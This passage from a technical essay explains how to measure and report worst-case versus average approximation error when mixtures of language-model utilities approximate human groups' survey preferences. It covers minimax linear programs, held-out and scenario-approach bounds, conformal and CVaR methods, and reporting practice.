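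### The minimax fit on observed questions

The 2021 survey wave has 416 cells if each of its 104 questions has four answers. For fixed weights, we can find the worst-case error on these cells by computing all 416 residuals and taking the largest absolute value.

The smallest worst-case error that any allowed weights can reach takes slightly more work. Let vⱼ(a, y) be the probability that model j gives to answer a on question y, and let u(a, y) be the group's share. With nine models, the minimax fit solves this problem:

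minimise t, subject to

- w₁v₁(a, y) + … + w₉v₉(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ t for every observed cell,
- u(a, y) − w₁v₁(a, y) − … − w₉v₉(a, y) − c ≤ t for every observed cell,
- w₁, …, w₉ ≥ 0.

The first two lines keep every residual between −t and t. The unknowns (the nine weights, the constant c and t) enter every line linearly, so this is a linear program. The earlier study's rule that the weights add up to 1 is one more linear equation. With 11 unknowns and 832 inequalities for the residuals, standard software finds the exact answer in well under a second.

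The minimax fit can differ a lot from the least-squares fit. In the umbrella example, the approximation was 0.02 too high in nine cells and 0.40 too high in the tenth. Suppose only the constant can change.

| Choice of constant | RMSE | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Least squares (subtract 0.058) | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Minimax (subtract 0.21) | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The least squares fit alone is enough to bound the smallest possible worst-case error on the observed cells. That error is at least the fit's in-sample RMSE and at most its largest residual, so here it lies between 0.11 and 0.34. Collina and colleagues could have reported the largest residual next to the RMSE with one extra line of code.

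### Combinations of several users' answers

When providers can't personalise their systems, the guarantee needs the strong condition, which covers every combination of the users' answers. With twelve religious groups and four answers, each question has almost 17 million combinations, but nobody has to check them one by one.

In the later study, a provider's utility is the average of vⱼ(aᵢ, y) over the n groups. Its approximation is a weighted sum of the groups' utilities plus a constant. The residual is therefore

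e(a₁, …, aₙ, y) = c + r₁(a₁, y) + … + rₙ(aₙ, y), where rᵢ(a, y) = λᵢuᵢ(a, y) − vⱼ(a, y)/n.

Each term depends on only one group's answer, and the condition allows any combination of answers. To make the sum as large as possible, we can pick the answer with the largest term for each group separately. Picking the smallest terms gives the lowest possible sum. The worst-case error on question y is the larger of these two extremes in absolute value:

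max( | c + Σ maxₐ rᵢ(a, y) | , | c + Σ minₐ rᵢ(a, y) | ).

For example, suppose there are two groups, both have a weight of 0.4, and c is 0.05.

| Answer | Model's probability | Group 1's share | Group 2's share | Group 1's term | Group 2's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

The highest residual is 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.09, when group 1 answers A and group 2 answers B. The lowest is 0.05 − 0.06 − 0.17 = −0.18, when group 1 answers C and group 2 answers A, so the worst-case error is 0.18. Collina and colleagues sampled combinations according to the groups' shares, so they would draw the second combination only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent of the time.

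With twelve groups, this method needs 48 terms per question instead of 17 million combinations. The minimax fit is still a linear program. For each question and group, we add one variable that is at least as large as every term in the group and another that is no larger than any of them. For 104 questions and twelve groups, this takes about 10,000 inequalities, while listing every combination would take 3.5 billion.

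The shortcut works because the provider's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each user. It also works for the logarithmic and Brier scores that Collina and colleagues tried. It fails when the provider's utility depends on combinations of users, as with a company that profits only if most users adopt its product. If the utility is within ε_P of a separable one, the shortcut is off by at most ε_P.

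Under the strong condition, the fit with the smallest error doesn't always give the best guarantee, because a user's possible loss is twice the error ε divided by the provider's weight on her. An error of 0.05 with a weight of 0.10 allows a loss of up to 1.0, while an error of 0.06 with a weight of 0.20 allows only 0.6. A researcher can require a minimum weight on the user, solve the program for several minimums and keep the fit with the lowest possible loss. Reporting RMSE and the transfer factor separately doesn't show this tradeoff.

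### Noise and the number of cells

The largest residual is much more sensitive to noise than RMSE. Suppose a mixture of models matches a group's true shares exactly, but each measured share has a normally distributed sampling error with standard deviation 0.03, as for a group of 280 respondents. The table shows what a researcher would typically measure if the errors are independent.

| Cells | RMSE | Largest residual |
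|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 40,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With 400 cells, noise alone produces a largest residual of nearly 0.1, even though the true worst-case error is zero. Even without noise, the largest residual of a fixed fit cannot fall as researchers add questions, so a short survey tends to make a market look better than a long survey does.

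We can bound all the sampling errors at once, since subtracting the average noise variance corrects the mean squared error but not a maximum. With 400 cells and a standard error of 0.03, we can be 95 percent confident that every measured share is within about 0.12 of the true share. In that case, replacing the measured shares with the true ones changes each residual by at most 0.12, whatever the weights, so the minimax value also changes by at most 0.12. A researcher who wants to rule out an ε of 0.05 therefore needs a measured minimax value above 0.17.

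Reducing this margin to 0.01 would take about 37,000 respondents in the group, but the whole 2021 wave had 2,596. So although the calculation takes little compute, measuring the worst-case error precisely for a small demographic group can require a prohibitively large survey.

An easier check is to split the respondents at random into two halves. The researcher fits the weights and finds the worst cell with the first half, then measures the residual at that cell with the second half. The first measurement tends to be too large because the researcher picked the cell for its large residual, a bias the second measurement doesn't have. For a group of 280, the second measurement has a standard error of about 0.04, so a value of 0.25 would be strong evidence of a real failure.

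### From observed questions to all questions

If the theorem's states are only the survey questions and the shares have no noise, the minimax value equals ε*. If the states include other questions, the minimax value is a lower bound on ε*, because weights that keep the error within ε* in every state also keep it within ε* on the survey questions.

An upper bound requires some knowledge about the unobserved cases. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, give one that assumes the residual changes gradually from case to case and every small neighbourhood of cases has some minimum probability. A large enough random sample is then likely to include a case from every neighbourhood, so the true minimum can't be much higher than the minimum on the sample.

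The required number of cases grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose the cases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the residual changes by at most 1 per unit, and the fit has 11 unknowns. Then about 170 cases bring the minimax value within 0.1 of ε* with 95 percent confidence. In a six-dimensional cube, the same precision takes about 210 million cases. The bound can't be used for survey questions unless there is a meaningful distance between questions.

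### The largest error on held-out questions

A weaker bound limits only the share of unseen questions with large errors, and it requires no smoothness. Suppose a researcher fixes the weights and then tests them on 100 new questions drawn independently from the population of interest. Let each question's score be the largest absolute residual among its answers, and let R be the highest of the 100 scores.

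1. Let s be the score that exactly 3 percent of questions in the population exceed.
2. A random question has a score of at most s with probability 0.97.
3. All 100 questions have scores of at most s with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048.
4. R can be below s only if all 100 scores are. So with at least 95 percent confidence, no more than 3 percent of future questions have a score above R.

With 95 percent confidence, the share of all questions that would score above the highest of n held-out scores is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Lowering this limit to 1 percent takes 299 held-out questions, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 2,995. No finite number lowers it to zero. The researcher can instead use the second-highest score, which depends less on one odd question, but with 100 questions this raises the limit from about 3 percent to 4.7 percent.

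This result can be used to bound the user's loss in the market game. Suppose R is 0.10, no residual exceeds 1, and people bring questions to the systems at the same rates as in the test. The average residual in the proof is then at most 0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.127 in absolute value, both in equilibrium and after a provider switches. The user's loss is therefore at most about 0.25, compared with 0.20 if the error were within 0.10 everywhere. The providers can't weaken this bound by steering her towards particular answers, because each score already covers the worst answer to the question.

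With survey shares, R limits the measured residuals of future questions, and these residuals include noise. If the noise is symmetric, it enlarges the worst residual on a question at least half the time, so the share of questions whose true residual exceeds R is at most about 6 percent instead of 3.

Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2023), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, give more general limits for a fixed model. A researcher can pick any ranked score and predict the errors in a batch of any size. In one example, they fitted a model of house prices to 15,000 Californian city blocks and tested it on 150 others. The average error was about $35,000, but the limit had to be almost $80,000 to cover the error on the next block with 90 percent probability.

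Their method requires the test and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but not independent. A random sample from a fixed list meets this condition, so a researcher could fit weights on some of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions, test them on 100 chosen at random from the rest, and draw a conclusion about the others. The test questions needn't resemble the training questions. A sample of 100 questions from real conversations with AI systems would be a more relevant test of weights fitted to a Pew survey, if the researcher could survey people on the answers.

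People may ask different questions once a new system is available. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) deals with decisions that change the distribution of the cases they apply to. It proves its guarantee for a fixed decision, using cases from the distribution that decision produces. For a chatbot, this would mean sampling questions after its release.

### Why pooled cross-validation residuals don't qualify

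Five-fold cross-validation on 100 questions also yields 100 held-out scores, but they come from five different fits, each tested on only 20 of the questions. For any one fit, applying the same formula to the highest of its 20 scores gives a limit of 14 percent. The limit would be 3 percent only if all 100 scores came from a single fit.

Suppose one of the five fits has large errors on 10 percent of questions. The probability that none of its 20 test questions reveals a large error is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If it were tested on all 100 questions, the probability would be about 3 in 100,000. The scores are also correlated, and a sixth fit, trained on all the data, has no held-out questions left to test it on.

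A single split avoids the problem but uses up data. With the 104 questions of the 2021 wave, a researcher could fit the weights on 52 and test them on the other 52. With 95 percent confidence, at most 5.6 percent of similar questions would then score above the highest score in the test half.

### Using the same questions to fit and to bound

The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, gives a guarantee without setting any data aside. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, study problems in which a researcher minimises a cost subject to constraints from N random cases. The minimax fit is such a problem, with t as the cost and each question supplying constraints. Let d be the number of unknowns, and let q be a share of unseen cases. The probability that the solution violates the constraints of more than q of them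 is at most

Σ C(N, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from N. This is the probability of getting fewer than d bad cases in N draws if each is bad with probability q.

The number of unknowns matters because at most d of the constraints determine the solution. Removing any of the others leaves the fit unchanged, so those cases act somewhat like held-out data. If the weights are already fixed and t is the only unknown, d = 1 and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^N, the same as for held-out questions.

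Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with a minimax fit. They draw 1,650 points at random and find the narrowest strip, centered on a straight line, that contains them all. The fit has three unknowns: the line's slope, its height and half the width of the strip. With a confidence of about 99.999 percent, the strip contains at least 99 percent of the distribution the points came from. For the same problem, an earlier bound gave a meaningless confidence of −47.4.

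A fit with nine language models has 11 unknowns, so it needs many more questions than a test of fixed weights does.

| Method | Questions | Share of future questions left out (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach, all questions used to fit | 104 | 16% |
| Single split, 52 to fit and 52 to test | 104 | 5.6% |
| Scenario approach | about 560 | 3% |

The split leaves out a smaller share, but it may allow a larger error because the researcher chooses the weights without seeing the test questions. The scenario bound can also be too pessimistic, since fewer constraints may determine the fit if, for example, several weights are zero.

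The theorem holds for any distribution of cases, but it requires the cases to be drawn independently and the problem to be convex in the unknowns. Weighted sums of fixed utilities meet the convexity requirement. Training a neural network generally doesn't, so a developer of a large reward model would have to use held-out data instead.

Conformal prediction is a related method that puts a band around a model's predictions. With 99 held-out questions, the researcher ranks the model's absolute errors from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the width of the band on either side. The true answer to a new exchangeable question then falls within the band with at least 95 percent probability. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a scenario program whose only unknown is the width. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*,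 prove that the basic guarantees of each theory can be recovered from the other.

The 95 percent is an average over all the calibration samples the researcher might have drawn, so a particular band may cover less. It is also an average over questions, so a band could fail on every question about a rare topic.

### Averages over the worst cases

None of these methods limits the size of the errors in the cases they leave out. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes those errors by averaging the scores over the worst few percent of cases. In the earlier market with two identical providers, one of the 200 states had a score of 1 and the rest had 0. The average score is 0.005 over all states, 0.1 over the worst 5 percent and 0.5 over the worst 1 percent.

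CVaR also bounds the harm from a change in the mix of questions. Suppose no question is more than 20 times as common in use as in the evaluation. The worst possible mix then contains only the 5 percent of questions with the worst scores, so the average score in use can't exceed the average over that 5 percent. The user's loss in the market game is at most twice this average.

In the two-provider market, one state was 102 times as common in use as in the evaluation, so the relevant group is the worst 1/102 of the states. That group's average score is 0.51, which limits the loss to 1.02, about half the limit from the coverage coefficient. This CVaR limit is still uninformative, and estimating it reliably would take many more than 200 states.

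Researchers already use such measures to limit harmful outputs from language models. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing the instructions that a company adds to every user's request. In the paper's example, a company has 25 candidates and wants to be 95 percent confident that the 80th percentile of toxicity is at most 0.125. The method calculates an upper limit on that percentile for each candidate and keeps the candidates whose limit is no higher than 0.125. It can also limit CVaR or the difference in median harm between groups of users.

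Their basic guarantees require test cases drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in use. They also extend some of the limits to test cases from a different distribution. For example, a hospital may have another hospital's notes and human-written summaries of them, but no such summaries of its own notes. The extension assumes that a given note would lead to the same errors at both hospitals.

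Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a machine scorer that may disagree with people about which answers are harmful. This resembles using a learned approximation in place of true preferences. Their method works as follows:

1. For each of many prompts, the language model drafts several answers. The machine scorer and human raters rate the harm in each.
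2. For every possible cutoff, the researchers keep the answers whose machine score is below it and record the worst human rating among them.
3. They estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. They choose the highest cutoff such that it and all lower cutoffs stay within the permitted risk.

In use, the system can return any answer below the cutoff, and it declines to respond if there is none. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the machine scorer is, though a poor scorer may make the system decline more often. The guarantee assumes independent prompts from the same population, bounded ratings, and a scorer trained on separate data. The main theorem also holds only in the limit of many prompts.

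For the market condition, a researcher could apply the same statistics to the questions' scores, but with 100 held-out questions, an estimate for the worst 5 percent would be based on only five of them.

### Searching for bad cases

A researcher can deliberately look for questions with large errors instead of sampling at random. The models' answer probabilities are easy to compute for any new question, but human answers are expensive. So the researcher could have a language model write thousands of questions, pick those on which all the providers agree but a group seems likely to disagree, and survey people only on those.

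In the two-provider market, a random sample of 100 of the 200 states misses the one bad state half the time, and the minimax value on the sample is then zero. A search for states where both providers want something the user doesn't would find the bad state. Adding it to the linear program raises the minimax value to 1 if the weights must sum to 1.

Adversarial search can only raise the lower bound on ε*. If it finds nothing, there may be no bad cases, or the search may have missed them. The questions it finds also can't be used in the held-out calculation, which requires a random sample. A practical study could use two sets of new questions, a random one to bound the share of large errors and a selected one to look for the largest error.

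### Average and exact worst-case regret in one simulation

If the true utility and the set of possible cases are known, a search can find the worst case exactly. Flanigan and Si did this with simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (July 2026). In their simulations, a decision rule chooses among five candidates, such as patients waiting for a kidney, each with five features between 0 and 1. The simulated person values a candidate by a weighted sum of the features, and an algorithm learns the weights from comparisons between two candidates.

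The person is sometimes undecided, either because important features favour different candidates or because no feature matters much to the choice. But the algorithm requires an answer and assumes that the person always follows the Bradley–Terry model. Flanigan and Si tested three other ways the person might answer when undecided, each with 40 random sets of true weights.

They estimated average regret from 300 random decisions. For the worst case, let ω* be the true weights, ω̂ the learned weights, and δ the features of the better candidate minus those of the candidate that the rule picks. The largest regret is the solution to a linear program with one unknown per feature:

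maximise ω* · δ, subject to ω̂ · δ ≤ 0 and every entry of δ between −1 and 1.

The first constraint ensures that the learned rule doesn't prefer the better candidate.

| How the person answers when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important feature that settles the choice | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

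Average regret is a percentage of the average difference between the best and worst candidates in a decision, and worst-case regret is a percentage of the largest possible difference. Worst-case regret is 15 to 42 times average regret, but these ratios are rough because the denominators differ. Coin flips lead to the lowest average regret, but going by the most important feature leads to lower worst-case regret. Flanigan and Si explain that this habit gives too much weight to features that are important, so its mistakes tend to cause less regret.

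A smaller example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.8 and 0.2, and the learned weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If each decision offers two candidates with random features, the learned rule loses about 3 percent of the available utility on average. Its worst case is a candidate who leads by two thirds on the first feature but trails by 1 on the second. The learned rule gives both candidates the same score and may pick the wrong one, for a loss of 0.8 × 2/3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.33. Few random pairs produce a loss close to that, so the average stays low.

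Nobody knows real people's true weights, but if their answers narrow the weights down to a region with flat sides, a researcher can solve the linear program once for each corner of the region and take the largest result. This method would suit the heart-transplant study, which also assumed that utility is a weighted sum. The result would still depend on that assumption and on which outcomes count as possible. Flanigan and Si allow every combination of features, including those of candidates who might never appear in practice.

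## How should an average-case proxy be reported?

Flanigan and Si could report worst-case regret alongside average regret because they had invented the true weights. Researchers who study real people often have only an average error. Readers can still judge that error if the researchers state what the theorem assumes, how their measurement differs from that assumption, and what guarantee would follow.

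Recent guidance covers parts of this. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft on testing language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. Much of its advice applies here, though it has no item for a theorem that assumes one kind of error when the researchers measured another.

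### The assumption and the measurement

A report should give the theorem's assumption in full, including the words "for every action and every state". Otherwise readers may think "approximation error" means an average in the theorem, as it does in the experiment.

The report should then name the measured error and state whether it is a lower or upper bound on ε. An in-sample RMSE computed from exact utilities is a lower bound on the best achievable ε, but a cross-validated RMSE, or one computed from noisy utilities, may not be. Reporting the in-sample, cross-validated and noise-corrected values lets readers see how much these differences matter.

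The utilities need a similar explanation. Kapoor and colleagues note that the outcome in a study usually represents something that can't be observed directly, as when researchers use grade point average to measure academic performance. They ask authors to define the outcome precisely and say how it could differ from the underlying concept. In the later market study, the share of a group that chose an answer represents the group's utility for it. Even a perfect measurement of the worst-case error would not show whether those shares capture what the group's members want.

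### Questions, respondents and folds

Because the RMSE depends on the evaluation distribution, researchers should report where the questions came from, how they chose them, how much weight each one had, and what wider set of questions the sample represents. Kapoor and colleagues warn that enlarging an unrepresentative sample can narrow the confidence interval without reducing the bias, which gives false confidence.

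*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they depend on which questions happened to be in the test. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

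The same distinction determines what "every state" means in the market theorem. If the states are only the 104 questions in the 2021 survey wave, all the sampling error comes from the respondents. If the questions are a sample of everything one could ask about global attitudes, the RMSE needs an interval that also allows for the choice of questions.

The report should also say what the researchers kept together when they split the data. Kapoor and colleagues recommend putting all of a patient's records in the same fold, because a model looks better than it is when it is tested on a patient whose other records were in its training data. In a survey, all the answers to a question, or to a block of nearly identical questions, should stay in the same fold. The report should also give the number of respondents in each group, which determines the noise in the shares.

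Finally, Kapoor and colleagues ask authors to list the settings in which they don't expect their findings to hold. For the market studies, these could include medical questions, newer language models and groups without fitted weights.

### Intervals

An RMSE of 0.05 from ten questions is much weaker evidence than the same figure from a thousand. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, along with the number of questions. If related questions are grouped into clusters, the report should also give the number of clusters.

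Clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. About a ninth as many independent questions would give the larger error. Treating each answer in a survey as a separate observation similarly understates the error. With cross-validation, the report should also say how the researchers calculated the interval, since the common methods often produce intervals that are too narrow.

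When two fits use the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference in error on each question and putting the interval around the average difference. Suppose two religious groups have RMSEs of 0.050 and 0.055 on the 77 questions of the 2017 wave. Their mean squared errors are about 0.00250 and 0.00303. If the standard error of each is 11 percent of its value, the difference is 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. But the same questions are probably hard for both groups. If the groups' squared errors have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the second group is harder to approximate.

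### The worst group and the worst questions

The market theorems guarantee something to every user, so a report should give the error for the worst group as well as the mean. It should also correct both figures for noise, which affects small groups most.

The largest residual is the closest available measurement to the theorem's assumption, but it tends to grow with the number of cells. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest is typically about 0.16 among 400 cells and 0.19 among 4,000. The 95th percentile of their absolute values is about 0.10 in both cases, so it is better for comparing surveys of different lengths. A report should give both numbers and identify the question with the largest residual, so that readers can see whether the question was badly worded or concerns something important.

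*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, reports average and stricter scores side by side. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average score was 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

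A model that is right 97 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of being right four times in a row if its mistakes are independent. Someone deciding whether to automate a task therefore needs the stricter score too. Kelly and colleagues also report where the failures occur. Prompts that test visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

Their stricter score is still an average over families, not a worst case. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from prompts that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Readers can tell because the researchers describe how they selected the prompts.

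Averages can also hide different patterns of error. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent. One consists of word problems about tables, and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their performance varied more from question to question. Someone who cares about the worst question would need to know about this difference.

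Publishing the residuals is the simplest way to let readers check all of this. For a group in the 2021 wave, the file would hold about 416 numbers, from which anyone could compute the RMSE, the largest residual or any percentile. Promising to share data on request is less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which researchers requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that included this promise and failed to get it for 93 percent of them.

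### From the error to the guarantee

A report should list every factor that multiplies the error in the theorem. In the personalised game, if each provider's utility is exactly a sum of separate terms for the users, the only factor is 2. In the anonymous game, the transfer factor also applies, and it can matter more than the error. If the researchers use an average-error version of the theorem instead, they need to report the coverage coefficients.

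Factors of 2 are easy to omit. When Collina and colleagues compare the two games in their findings, they give the slack in the personalised game as ε_U, although their theorem gives 2ε_U. An error of 0.05 therefore allows a loss of 0.10. The missing factor hardly affects their conclusion, because the slack in the anonymous game can be larger by orders of magnitude.

Researchers should also report how they averaged a transfer factor over folds. Suppose the largest weight that any provider places on a user is 0.20 in four folds and 0.01 in the fifth. The transfer factors are then 5, 5, 5, 5 and 100, which average 24. Averaging the weights first gives 0.162, and so a transfer factor of 6.2. With an error of 0.05, the slack is 2.4 by the first method and 0.62 by the second.

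Researchers should then put the RMSE into the theorem as if it were the worst-case error and report the resulting guarantee, labelled as hypothetical. Readers can then see whether the guarantee would be useful if the proxy were perfect. For example, a hypothetical bound of 0.10 on the loss could justify a closer look at the largest residuals. If the bound is above 1, the fit gives no guarantee even on this favourable assumption, although different weights might have a smaller transfer factor.

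### Squared errors, roots and percentages

Because of the square root, a percentage reduction in the mean squared error isn't the same percentage reduction in the RMSE. If the mean squared error falls by a fraction r, the RMSE falls by

1 − √(1 − r).

A 52 percent reduction in mean squared error leaves 48 percent of it. The square root of 0.48 is 0.69, so the RMSE falls by 31 percent.

| Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in RMSE |
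|---|---|
| 52% | 31% |
| 71% | 46% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first three rows show the reductions that Collina and colleagues found for ETHICS and MovieLens in their earlier study. The RMSE column is more relevant to the theorem because RMSE and ε are both on the scale of the utilities.

A percentage reduction in error does not determine the absolute error. Suppose the best single provider has an RMSE of 0.40 in one market and 0.04 in another, and a mixture cuts the mean squared error by 52 percent in both. The RMSE falls to 0.28 in the first market and 0.028 in the second. If these RMSEs are taken at face value, the user could lose up to 0.55 in the first market but only 0.06 in the second. A large percentage reduction may also just mean that the best single provider was poor.

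Mean squared errors can look misleadingly small on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of 50 people answering one question, the mean squared error was 0.116, but the RMSE was 0.34. Errors measured on other scales need to be converted. If people rate films from 1 to 5 stars, an RMSE of 0.4 stars is 0.1 on the theorem's scale, because the full range is 4 stars.

### Claims that the evidence can support

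A study that says the market alignment condition holds should state the ε. In the later market study, the weights need not add up to 1, so they can all be zero or arbitrarily close to it. The approximation is then essentially a constant, and a constant of 0.5 is within 0.5 of every utility between 0 and 1. Every group therefore meets the approximation requirement with an ε of about 0.5, but the guarantee is worthless because it permits a loss of about 1, the full range of utility.

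The table gives some more specific claims and the evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The mixture fits better than any single provider | A paired comparison on held-out questions |
| The data are consistent with the condition at ε = 0.05 | An RMSE, corrected for noise and estimated weights, that is not clearly above 0.05 |
| The condition fails for every ε below 0.08 | A lower confidence limit of 0.08 on the RMSE of the best allowed weights, or on the minimax value |
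| Errors stay within 0.10 on all but 3 percent of such questions | Fixed weights and 100 new random questions, with no residual above 0.10 |
| The condition holds at ε = 0.10 | A bound of 0.10 on the residual at every cell, including an allowance for noise |

"Consistent with" is the weakest of the claims about ε. A study with only ten questions can rule out few values of ε, so its results are consistent with many. The phrase is more informative if the researchers also report which values they ruled out.

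Anyone who makes the claim about 3 percent of questions should also state its 95 percent confidence level and, if they use survey shares, say that the claim is about measured residuals.

A researcher could support the last claim by checking every cell in a fixed list or by deriving the bound from known utilities, as in the example with two drug companies. They could also combine measurements with a justified assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the residual can change.

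### The wording of the two market studies

In the later study, Collina and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their proxy in the passage on measurement. They note that the language models in the data aren't competing for users, so the experiment tests only the condition on utilities. They name the unit of splitting, show standard errors, and report the transfer factors and the hardest groups. The main omissions are the largest residual and the guarantee that each measured error would imply.

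Collina and colleagues are less careful in the introduction, where they write, "We find that Weak Market Alignment holds". They explain that mixtures of the providers' utilities approximate the users' utilities well, but they give no ε and don't say that the error is an average. Someone who read only the introduction could conclude that they had verified the theorem's assumption. A more accurate version would be "On average over held-out survey questions, mixtures of provider utilities closely approximate each group's preferences, which is consistent with Weak Market Alignment."

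They also write in the introduction that errors for the strong condition are roughly 40 percent larger than for the weak one, "as theory predicts". The theory shows that the strong condition is more demanding, but it doesn't predict a ratio between the errors of two fits that approximate different quantities. In the findings, they put the difference at 30 to 40 percent and point out that the fits have different targets.

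Most of the claims in the earlier study are comparative. Collina and colleagues conclude that a mixture can be much better aligned with a user than any single model, and that this "supports our main conceptual contention" that a good mixture may be easier to obtain than a good single model. The percentage reductions in mean squared error are appropriate evidence for this. But they also say in the abstract that the mixtures include "a good approximation" of the user's utility. That is a claim about absolute error, which percentage reductions can't support.

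They describe the simulations of the game as "consistent with our theory". That wording fits the evidence, because in those simulations they computed ε as a maximum, not an average.

### A model report

A report with all of these items can be short. In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

The theorem for personalised systems assumes that a non-negative mixture of the nine providers' utilities is within ε of each group's utility for every answer to every question. We measured each mixture's average error, which cannot exceed its worst-case error. From 10,000 health questions that people had asked a chatbot, we drew 204 at random, fitted the weights on 104 and tested them on the other 100. After we subtracted sampling noise, the RMSE was 0.050 overall (95 percent interval 0.043 to 0.056) and 0.060 for the worst of five groups. The largest measured residual was 0.21, and on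 95 questions none exceeded 0.17. The theorem limits each group's loss to 2ε, with no transfer factor, so the limit would be 0.12 if ε were 0.06 and 0.42 if ε were 0.21. With 95 percent confidence, at most 3 percent of the untested questions would have a measured residual above 0.21, but we do not know how large those residuals could be.

The abstract of the same invented study could read: "Mixtures of nine providers' utilities came within 0.21 of five groups' measured preferences on all 100 test questions, with a typical error of 0.05."
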